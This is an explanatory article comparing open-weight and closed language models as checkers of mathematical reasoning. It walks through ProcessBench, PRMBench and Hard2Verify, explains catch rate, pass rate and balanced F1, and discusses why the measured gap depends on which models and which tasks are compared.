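# Open-weight and closed models as checkers of reasoning: how large the gap is and what explains it

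## What a verifier does and how its accuracy is measured

A verifier is a model that judges whether a piece of reasoning is correct and often points to where it goes wrong. The reasoning usually comes from another model, but it may come from a person. Researchers build verifiers from both open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. In several evaluations, open-weight models have been worse than closed ones at checking reasoning.

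Open-weight models trail closed ones in several tests, but the size of the gap depends on the task and on which models are compared. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) found no deficit for two of three cheap open-weight models that graded olympiad proofs with a correct solution beside them. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), small open-weight models had no correct solution to consult and trailed by up to about 10 points. The widest gap comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, in a test of finding mistakes in research papers. The best closed model found 77.4% of the known issues and the best open-weight model found 51.5%, but three other closed models finished within 3 points of that open-weight model. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably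 Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), models checked the work of AI agents against lists of criteria, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came second on research reports and fourth on coding.

### Why anyone checks the steps

The easiest way to check a solution is to compare its final answer with an answer key, but this misses solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians look for errors in model-written solutions whose final answers were right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 3.5% of those solutions contained a wrong step. The share was 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set that reaches olympiad level. The solutions came from Llama and Qwen models of 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. The rise with difficulty matters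 more, because people want verifiers most for hard problems.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher figures for three small open-weight models, with flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of their correct answers. However, an automatic score identified these flaws. On GSM8K, it flagged 55.4% of correct answers, while experts found flaws in 3.5% on the same problem set. The two studies had only some models in common, but a difference that large suggests that the score treats many things as flaws that a mathematician would accept.

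A proof often has no final answer to compare, so a person or a machine has to read the argument itself.

Verifiers have three main uses. The first is grading, such as counting how many of a new model's proofs are valid. Grayzel points out that the judge must stay fixed for a whole study, so researchers have to pay for it again with every experiment. The second is selection, where a system writes several candidate solutions or next steps and keeps the one the verifier rates highest. The third is supplying rewards in training. The usual method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, gives a model credit when its final answer matches the known one, which a program can check by comparing strings. A program can't check proofs this way because they have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) instead describes training a verifier for proofs and then using its judgements to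 train the model that writes them. A verifier that accepts flawed proofs does more damage in training than in grading, because the training then rewards the flaws.

### Critics, reward models and hidden training

There are two kinds of verifier. A generative critic, which some papers call a judge, is a language model prompted to write a critique and then a verdict. A process reward model, or PRM, is trained to score each reasoning step without writing a critique. The user picks a threshold, and every step that scores below it counts as wrong.

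PRMs need training examples with a label for each step. Human experts can write these labels, but this is slow. The labels can also be produced automatically by having a model finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it reaches the right final answer. A step that often leads to the right answer gets a good label. Zheng and colleagues criticize this method because the labels depend heavily on the model that finishes the solutions, and because a wrong step can get a good label when the solution still ends at the right answer. Critics have a further advantage over PRMs because they can write at length about a difficult step before judging it.

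All the PRMs tested in *ProcessBench* are open models, as are those that Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested on proofs by frontier models in *Hard2Verify*. Both studies used closed models only as critics. A fair comparison of open and closed models therefore includes only critics, since averaging over all the open models would mix the difference in access with the difference between PRMs and critics.

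"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", which most of these papers use. Many developers publish a model's parameters but withhold its training data and code. The *K2-Horizon* team released all three and notes that others rarely do. Closed developers disclose even less. The result tables in *K2-Horizon* list parameter counts for the open-weight models but show dashes for the closed ones, and Pandit and colleagues call the training methods of closed frontier models "a secret".

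A comparison of open-weight and closed models can show that a gap exists, but it cannot by itself show the cause. If a closed model catches more errors than an open-weight one, it may be larger, it may have been trained on better data, its developer may have trained it specifically to check reasoning, or it may use more computation on each answer. All of these can differ at once, and an outsider can measure hardly any of them. Even thinking time, meaning how much a model writes to itself before it answers, is hard to match across developers. Grayzel ran each model at the strongest setting it offers and warns that the settings are not comparable. Evidence about causes has to come from experiments that change one thing and keep the rest fixed, such as giving the same model more thinking time, a different prompt, a correct solution to consult, or further training.

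Nor does being closed guarantee much. In *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about supplied texts, the closed GPT-5.4-mini scored below several open-weight models.

### Three tasks on one flawed solution

Tests of verifiers use three different tasks, and one example from *ProcessBench* illustrates all three. The problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote a five-step solution. The last column of the table shows the results for a hypothetical verifier that solved the problem itself, found that its answer differed from the solution's, and marked only the last line as wrong.

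| Step | What the solution does | Correct label | Invented verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes that the cosine repeats every 360° | sound | sound |
| 2 | Subtracts 360° from 568° and gets cos 568° = cos 208° | sound | sound |
| 3 | Claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so that cos 208° = cos(−28°) | flawed | sound |
| 4 | Replaces cos(−28°) by cos 28°, because the cosine is an even function | flawed | sound |
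| 5 | Concludes that *n* = 28 | flawed | flawed |

The mistake is in step 3. The true identity has a minus sign, cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the correct answer is 152.

*Labelling every step* means producing the whole third column. Steps 4 and 5 are harder to label. Step 4 makes a true claim about the cosine, but applies it to an expression that should never have appeared. Pandit and colleagues count any step that builds on an error as wrong, even if its own algebra is valid. Under that rule, the invented verifier caught one of the three flawed steps and passed both sound ones.

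*Judging the whole solution*, the most forgiving of the tasks, means deciding only whether everything in it is correct. Pandit and colleagues derive this verdict from the step labels, so a single flawed step makes the whole solution incorrect. Naik and colleagues ask the model directly for "correct" or "incorrect". The invented verifier gets full credit because it found something wrong.

The *first-error task* asks for the earliest wrong step, or for a statement that there is none. The right answer is step 3 and the invented verifier answers step 5, so it scores nothing. Zheng and colleagues chose this task for *ProcessBench* because it avoids the dispute over steps 4 and 5: once a premise is false, they argue, whether a later step is "correct" becomes debatable. (They number steps from zero, so their label for this solution is 2, and −1 stands for a solution with no error.)

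The annotators looked for four kinds of error: wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. The last kind matters most in proofs, where a true claim without sufficient support still fails.

A verifier, like a solver, can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores its verifiers both with and without checking their explanations. GPT-5.5, a closed model, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts about what was wrong.

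### From two rates to one number

A verifier can misjudge flawed reasoning or reject sound reasoning, so two rates describe its accuracy. The catch rate is the share of flawed steps or solutions that it judges correctly. On the first-error task, this requires identifying the step where the first error occurs. The pass rate is the share of sound steps or solutions that it accepts.

Neither rate means much alone, because a verifier that calls everything flawed has a perfect catch rate on tests that require only a verdict, and one that approves everything has a perfect pass rate. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead because it depends on the proportion of flawed work in the test. In one of Grayzel's samples, human graders had failed 71.5% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof without reading it would have agreed with them that often.

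Most of the evaluations therefore combine the two rates so that each counts equally, whatever the mix. With *C* for the catch rate and *P* for the pass rate, balanced accuracy is the ordinary average and balanced F1 the harmonic mean:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{C+P}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{balanced F1} = \frac{2CP}{C+P}$$

A verifier that catches 50% of the flawed solutions and passes 80% of the sound ones has a balanced accuracy of (50 + 80)/2 = 65 and a balanced F1 of (2 × 50 × 80)/130 = 61.5. A second verifier approves nearly everything, catching 2% of the flawed solutions and passing 98% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is 50, which makes it look mediocre. Its balanced F1 is (2 × 2 × 98)/100 = 3.9, which better reflects that it finds almost no errors.

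A little algebra shows where the difference comes from:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} - \text{balanced F1} = \frac{(C-P)^2}{2(C+P)}$$

Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 are the same when the two rates are equal, and balanced F1 drops below balanced accuracy as the rates move apart. The choice of metric can therefore greatly change the measured gap. The two verifiers above are 15 points apart in balanced accuracy and almost 58 in balanced F1.

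Real models behave like this too. On the first-error task of *Hard2Verify*, the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B passed 97.6% of the sound solutions and found the error in 1.3% of the flawed ones, which gives 49.4 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in balanced F1. The closed GPT-5 led it by 21 points on the first measure and by 67 on the second. The choice can even reverse the order. OpenAI's closed o4-mini was 3.3 points ahead of the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120B in balanced accuracy on the same task and 3.0 points behind it in balanced F1, because o4-mini passed more sound solutions and caught fewer errors. (Neither lead is worth much. The published percentages imply only 42 sound solutions in that test, so a single one moves the pass rate by 2.4 points.)

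A score of 50 also means different things on different tasks. When the verdict is yes or no, random guessing scores 50 on both measures. On the first-error task, a guesser must also pick the right step, and on a five-step solution with six possible answers, a random guess is right one time in six. A verifier can therefore score well below 50 on this task without doing worse than chance. A model with a balanced accuracy very near 50 often approves nearly everything.

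The choice of task can widen a gap as much as the scoring formula does. In *GRACE*, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 4.0 points at spotting flawed steps, and by 13.6 points when the verifier also had to name the type of error. The 26-point gap in *K2-Horizon*'s paper search is in catch rate only. False alarms carry no penalty, so a model that reports more suspected issues has an advantage.

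These papers define the same terms differently, which makes them easy to misread when compared. For Pandit and colleagues, a "positive" is a sound step, so their true positive rate is the pass rate. For Naik and colleagues, a positive is a flawed proof. Grayzel works partly on the same collection of graded proofs as Naik and colleagues but counts a valid proof as a positive, so approving a flawed proof is a false positive in his paper and a false negative in theirs. On the olympiad scale of 0 to 7, Grayzel also counts a 6 as a pass, while Naik and colleagues accept only a 7 in their main results. Grayzel uses "recall" for the share of valid proofs accepted, while *K2-Horizon* uses it for the share of errors found. Zheng and colleagues use "F1" for the harmonic mean of catch rate and pass rate, while Grayzel uses the older definition, which combines recall with precision, the share of accepted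 proofs that are valid. "Catch rate" and "pass rate" avoid most of this confusion because they describe what the verifier did.

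## The ProcessBench comparison on school and competition problems

In ProcessBench (December 2024), the source of the cosine example, Zheng and colleagues found that the best open-weight critic beat one closed model by almost 10 points and trailed another by more than 16. Those models are now old, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest, but researchers still report scores on the test.

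A few earlier tests also required models to find the first error. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes MR-GSM8K, which used grade-school problems, and MR-Ben, which covered seven fields including physics, medicine and code.

### How ProcessBench works

The test has 3,400 solutions, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families generated them. In each set, half of the solutions end in the right answer. Some models start a new paragraph for every line and others rarely do, so Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B divide all the solutions into steps of similar size.

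At least three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more read it, and the team discarded any solution on which no three experts agreed. The whole process removed about 30% of the solutions, which probably made the test easier. The first three experts all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained. The exact location of an error is sometimes debatable, which may limit how high any verifier can score.

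The experts had a reference solution beside them because they had hesitated without one. The critics had only the problem and the numbered steps.

Most of the PRMs label each step directly as right or wrong, but the two from the company Skywork needed a threshold to do so. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest balanced F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the other three sets. Because a threshold chosen on easy problems could be wrong for hard ones, they also tried the best threshold for each set. This raised the larger Skywork model's score only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH, so the threshold was not its main problem.

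### One closed model behind, another far ahead

The table gives balanced F1 for the two closed critics, three of the stronger open-weight critics, and three PRMs. OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | closed critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
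| GPT-4o | closed critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | open critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open critic | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open critic | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | open PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | open PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
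| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | open PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

QwQ beat GPT-4o on all four sets, and Qwen2.5-72B nearly matched GPT-4o. But o1-mini was far ahead of all three, and its lead over QwQ grew from 5 points on GSM8K to 29 on OlympiadBench and 21 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues concluded that open models were catching up at solving problems but were still far behind at critiquing solutions.

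That conclusion rests on a single closed model. The two closed models are 26 points apart, more than the 16 points between o1-mini and QwQ. In each group, the best model was the one that reasons at length. This suggests that reasoning at length mattered at least as much as whether the weights were open, although the models also differ in size and training.

The averages also hide very different kinds of mistakes. These are the critics' results on OlympiadBench, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published rates:

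| Critic | Catch rate | Pass rate | Balanced F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4 | 54.6 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 92.6 | 54.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.0 | 94.1 | 46.7 | 62.6 |

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted nearly all the correct solutions but missed most of the errors. QwQ caught many more errors but rejected almost half of the correct solutions, and these false alarms explain most of the gap between it and o1-mini. Llama and Qwen beat GPT-4o and QwQ in balanced accuracy, while o1-mini ranks first on either measure.

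The open-weight critics also had more attempts. Zheng and colleagues ran each of them eight times on every solution and took the most common verdict. GPT-4o gave one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and o1-mini gave one ordinary sampled answer. With greedy decoding, QwQ's average falls from 71.5 to 49.1, Qwen2.5-72B's from 61.2 to 58.5, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 58.0 to 55.1, which puts all three below GPT-4o. QwQ's win over GPT-4o therefore depended on voting over eight answers, which GPT-4o did not get. However, greedy decoding may suit a reasoning model like QwQ especially badly, so 49.1 could understate how well it would do with one ordinary sampled answer.

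The weaker PRMs did badly on hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B was within 9 points of GPT-4o on GSM8K but more than 32 points behind it on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues also trained their own PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, on human step labels, and its score fell much less between the two benchmarks.

### PRMBench and inserted errors

A second test, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), appeared a month later, and the best open and closed models scored almost the same on it. It starts from correct solutions in PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions with human labels for each step. GPT-4o rewrote these solutions to contain particular kinds of flaws, producing 6,216 cases with about 83,000 step labels. The team checked a tenth of the cases by hand and judged the change correct in over 92% of them.

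The verifier labels every step, and its overall score combines an F1 for sound steps with one for flawed steps. Of the three groups of cases, *simplicity* covers redundant steps and circular reasoning, and *soundness* covers false statements and contradictions. *Sensitivity* covers missing conditions and subtle traps, along with some correct alternative solutions that the verifier should accept.

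| Verifier | Type | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | closed critic | 66.2 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| o1-mini | closed critic | 64.6 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | closed critic | 59.7 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open critic | 62.9 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | open critic | 56.4 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | open PRM | 54.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 68.2 |
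| Human readers | | 81.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 83.8 |

The best open critic, DeepSeek-R1, scored 1 point below the best closed ones. To save money, Song and colleagues ran R1 and o1-mini on only 394 cases, so a difference that small means little. All the models scored at least 15 points below the human readers.

The closed models' lead on PRMBench came from simplicity, which includes detecting redundant steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B beat every closed model on soundness and sensitivity but trailed them by a much wider margin on simplicity. A redundant step can still be correct, in which case ProcessBench's rules would not count it as an error. PRMBench therefore gives little evidence that closed models are better at finding mistakes.

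The gap looks much larger in group averages. The closed critics averaged 67.6 and the open ones 56.8, but the open group included two older MetaMath models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that scored below 50. The way researchers sort the models can also make the gap look larger. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models check the steps of tool-using agents, puts the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 in its "API-based" group with the closed models. Its open-source group therefore contains only Qwen3 models of up to 30 billion parameters and older Llama models.

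PRMBench has a weakness that ProcessBench avoids. GPT-4o wrote most of the benchmark's errors and was also one of the models tested, and errors written on request may not resemble those that models make by accident. QwQ beat GPT-4o by nearly 10 points on ProcessBench but trailed it by 3 on PRMBench. The two tests differ in task, scoring and prompts, so it is hard to say which difference caused the reversal.

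### Later open models and missing closed ones

Open-weight PRMs improved quickly after the first ProcessBench results. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported averages of 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Both beat GPT-4o and every open critic in the original table, including QwQ with eight votes. The larger model was still 9.6 points behind o1-mini.

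Progress by PRMs has been less clear since then. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRM that also reads the steps after the one it is judging. Its 14-billion-parameter version averaged 75.8, above the older 7-billion model but below the 72-billion one from January 2025. On PRMBench it scored 74.6, well above the closed models that Song and colleagues had tested. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) still used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as a baseline.

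The closed models used for comparison on ProcessBench have hardly changed. The GPRM results still list only GPT-4o and o1-mini. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so beating it doesn't show how an open model compares with current closed models.

General open-weight reasoning models have also gained on o1-mini. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, ran several of them on ProcessBench, again taking the most common of eight verdicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B gave exactly the right answer on 84.7% of the solutions. The rates published by Zheng and colleagues imply about 85 to 86% for o1-mini, depending on whether the four sets are pooled or averaged. By this rough comparison, an open-weight model had almost caught up in 2025 with o1-mini, which led by 16 points in December 2024, though the open-weight model used eight verdicts per solution instead of one.

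(The F1 scores in the two papers are not comparable, because Wu and colleagues, like Grayzel, combine precision and recall for sound solutions.)

Wu and colleagues also scored the models on the easier task of judging whether a solution contains any error. Most of the long-reasoning models exceeded 90% F1. Without an answer key, DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached 94.1 and gpt-oss-120B reached 94.2. When the models had to identify the exact step where the error occurred, the best F1 was 80.3.

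*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a test saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed on it. ProcessBench looks close to saturated as a test of noticing errors. Models have more room to improve at finding the exact step where an error occurs, but disagreements among the experts may account for part of that gap.

Telling a model that an error exists makes the task easier. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a run in which two small open models saw only flawed solutions and had to name the first wrong step. Qwen2.5-7B named it correctly in 52% of the GSM8K solutions, 38% of the MATH solutions and 33% of the Omni-MATH solutions. When Zheng and colleagues also allowed it to answer that nothing was wrong, its catch rates on the same three datasets were 7 to 11 points lower.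 The samples and procedures also differed, so the extra option may explain only part of the gap.

### Why the gap may be different on harder work

None of the models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions was a reasoning model, and their mistakes are comparatively simple. Wu and colleagues attribute the near-perfect detection scores to this. *Variation in Verification* (2025) supports the explanation with an experiment in which several verifiers judged solutions from weaker and stronger models. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, and verifiers easily rejected their solutions. Verifiers accepted more of the flawed solutions from strong models, which made an early mistake, such as forgetting a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A gap between open and closed verifiers that is small on obvious errors could therefore be much larger on errors like these.

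Final answers also help verifiers detect flawed solutions. Of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench, 1,700 (77%) end in a wrong answer, and a verifier that can solve the problem can detect all of these by comparing answers. A program that only compared final answers with the answer key would correctly judge whether a solution is flawed about 85% of the time. gpt-oss-120B reached 96.2% without the key, so it did more than compare answers. Comparing answers still helps a lot, but it isn't possible for most proofs.

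Wu and colleagues also tested verifiers with the correct final answer provided. On ProcessBench this made little difference to most models, probably because strong models can already work out these answers. The exact-step F1 of gpt-oss-120B fell from 80.3 to 78.8. On OPV-Bench, the team's own harder test, the answer helped all eleven models, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 rose from 64.7 to 71.2.

PRMs can make less use of this shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, they tested PRMs separately on flawed solutions with right final answers. On Omni-MATH, the 72-billion-parameter model found the first error in 64.5% of these, almost the same as its 64.8% for all flawed solutions in the set. A PRM of this type scores each step from the problem and the steps so far, so it can't use a wrong final answer to detect an earlier mistake, whereas a critic is given the whole solution. Zheng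 and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for critics, so the critics' scores could depend more on the final answer.

OPV-Bench gives some idea of how checkers do when better models write the solutions. Its 2,200 solutions come from a pool written by top models. Without the final answer, gpt-oss-120B's F1 for noticing an error fell from 94.2 on ProcessBench to 75.4 on OPV-Bench, and DeepSeek-R1-0528's fell from 94.1 to 73.6. The better models may not explain the whole drop, because the team mostly sent experts the solutions on which its own verifier had been least consistent, which favours difficult cases.

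The models' ranking also changed. When models had to name the exact step without the final answer, gpt-oss-120B had the highest F1 on ProcessBench but the lowest on OPV-Bench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best of the early PRMs on ProcessBench, also did much worse when Pandit and colleagues tested it on proofs by frontier models.

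## The Hard2Verify comparison on proofs by frontier models

Hard2Verify tests how well models check olympiad proofs written by leading closed models. The best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 6 to 11 points in balanced F1, depending on the task. Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released the test in October 2025 and presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026. They concluded that open-source verifiers lag closed ones "beyond a few standouts". The clearest standouts are gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, two open-weight models from OpenAI, which also made GPT-5, the best closed model in the test.

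### How the test works

The 80 problems come from ten competitions and became public in 2024 or 2025, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. Almost half were candidates for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 12 come from the Putnam, an American contest for university students. Open-ended problems, mostly proofs, account for 78.5% of the solutions, so a verifier can rarely rely on comparing final answers. By Pandit and colleagues' count, the share in ProcessBench is about 10%.

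GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution to every problem, without tools. The team dropped solutions that were garbled or had only a few very long steps, which left 200. The last column of the table follows from the published rates for each of these models.

| Author | Solutions | Steps | Sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 541 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 461 | 61% |
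| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72 | 858 | 53% |

Only 42 of the 200 solutions are sound from start to finish, and Claude wrote just four of them.

Fifty-two annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled the 1,860 steps. They had the official solutions and could also use language models. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, for over 500 hours in total. If annotators relied on a closed model, some labels may reflect its output, but the team does not report how often anyone did so.

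The annotators graded strictly, failing any step that made an unjustified leap, used a theorem without meeting its conditions, or rested on an earlier error. When a proof overlooked a case, no written step contained the mistake, so they marked the last step as wrong.

The verifiers saw the problem and the numbered steps but no official solution. The team tested seven closed critics, 16 open-weight critics and six open PRMs. Every reasoning model ran at its highest setting, and each critic could write at most about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.

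### How large the gap is

These are the balanced F1 scores of all seven closed critics and five of the open ones:

| Critic | Type | Steps | Whole solutions | First errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 78.7 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
| o3 | closed | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | open | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
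| gpt-oss-20B | open | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | closed | 68.1 | 81.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 64.0 | 77.9 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 62.3 | 72.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | open | 53.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

The scores of open-weight and closed models overlap a great deal. gpt-oss-120B came second of all the models at finding the first error, narrowly ahead of GPT-5-mini. Seven open-weight models beat Claude Sonnet 4 on that task, and five beat it at judging individual steps. GPT-4.1 did worse than 14 of the 16 open-weight models at judging steps.

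The apparent gap depends on which models represent each group. The next table gives the closed models' lead in points, with Qwen3-235B as the best open model from a company other than OpenAI. The medians cover all the critics but not the PRMs.

| Comparison | Measure | Steps | Whole solutions | First errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B | balanced F1 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B | balanced F1 | 21.8 | 11.7 | 18.9 |
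| Median closed and median open critic | balanced F1 | 22.3 | 15.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B | balanced accuracy | 8.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B | balanced accuracy | 14.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Median closed and median open critic | balanced accuracy | 13.3 | 10.0 | 9.6 |

The closed models lead in every row, by 6 to 22 points. Leaving out OpenAI's models roughly doubles the gap in balanced F1. This counts somewhat against the idea that openness itself explains the scores, since OpenAI's open models did much better than other companies' open models.

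When OpenAI's models are excluded from both the open-weight and closed groups, the best closed model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. It led Qwen3-235B by 19 points on steps but by less than 2 on first errors. In balanced accuracy on first errors, Qwen3-235B was 8 points ahead.

The medians also come from different mixes of models. Six of the seven closed critics are reasoning models, but five of the open ones (Kimi K2, Llama-3.3-70B and three Qwen2.5 models) are not. Among reasoning models only, the median gap in balanced F1 falls from 21.5 to 12.3 points on first errors and from 15.8 to 11.2 on whole solutions. The gap on steps stays at about 22 points.

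### Weak verifiers accept almost everything

Most critics accepted over 90% of the sound steps, and the lowest, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 84%. They differed far more in how many flawed steps they caught, from 10% for Llama-3.3-70B to 79% for GPT-5. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B both accepted between 94 and 95% of the sound steps, but GPT-5 caught 614 of the 780 flawed steps and gpt-oss-120B caught 481.

Most critics showed the same pattern on first errors. Four of them, however, accepted only 43 to 52% of the sound solutions: Gemini, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives nine of the 23 critics:

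| Critic | Type | Pass rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 78.6 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | open | 78.6 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 85.7 | 46.2 |
| o4-mini | closed | 92.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 85.7 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 81.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 92.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 97.6 | 1.3 |

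GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B have identical pass rates, so the whole gap between them comes from errors that gpt-oss-120B missed or located incorrectly. Gemini located more errors than gpt-oss-120B but rejected almost half of the sound solutions.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on Hard2Verify and two other sets of proofs. Strong and weak models had almost the same pass rates, but their catch rates varied widely. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a test from July 2026, the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 also accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones.

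Pandit and colleagues examined errors that Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, missed, and they give two examples. The first is in Gemini's solution to a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist. The solution had two polynomial expressions that were equal at one point, and it concluded that their coefficients must match. That only follows if the expressions are equal everywhere. For instance, *x*² and 3*x* both equal 9 when *x* = 3, but they are different polynomials. The annotator rejected the step because the equality "holds only at one point". Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning this gap. In the second example, it accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

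Both mistakes are gaps in an argument, and the instructions may have made such gaps easier to miss. The annotators had pages of rules about unjustified leaps, missing cases and vague arguments. The models' prompt defined a wrong step as one that is incorrect, inconsistent with what came before, or based on an earlier error, but did not say that a true but unproved claim should fail. Every critic got the same prompt, so this doesn't directly favour closed models. But some of the difference between open and closed models could come from how strictly each model interprets an incomplete instruction. The team did not test a prompt with the annotators' full rules.

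There is also evidence that a verifier sometimes accepts an error it is able to detect. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a verifier check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times. They kept the solutions on which it found the error in at least one attempt and declared everything correct in at least one other. They then measured the verifier's internal activity just before it judged the flawed step, and took the average difference between the attempts that caught the error and those that missed it. Adding this difference to its internal activity during later checks made the verifier stricter without retraining.

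The stricter verifier also rejected more of the correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues got better results by first predicting whether a solution was correct, then making the verifier stricter or more lenient accordingly. On Hard2Verify, the small open-weight Qwen3-8B scored 2.2 F1 points higher with this method than with voting over repeated checks, using a seventh of the computation. A low catch rate therefore partly reflects a model's threshold for rejecting a step, but the modest gain suggests that adjusting the threshold solves only part of the problem.

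### Does a verifier need to be able to solve the problem?

Pandit and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the critics roughly matches the models' ability to solve very hard problems. They suggest that checking may require some baseline of solving ability. This is plausible, since someone who can't prove a result may also fail to see why someone else's proof is wrong. It would also explain the gap between open-weight and closed models if the closed ones were simply better at mathematics.

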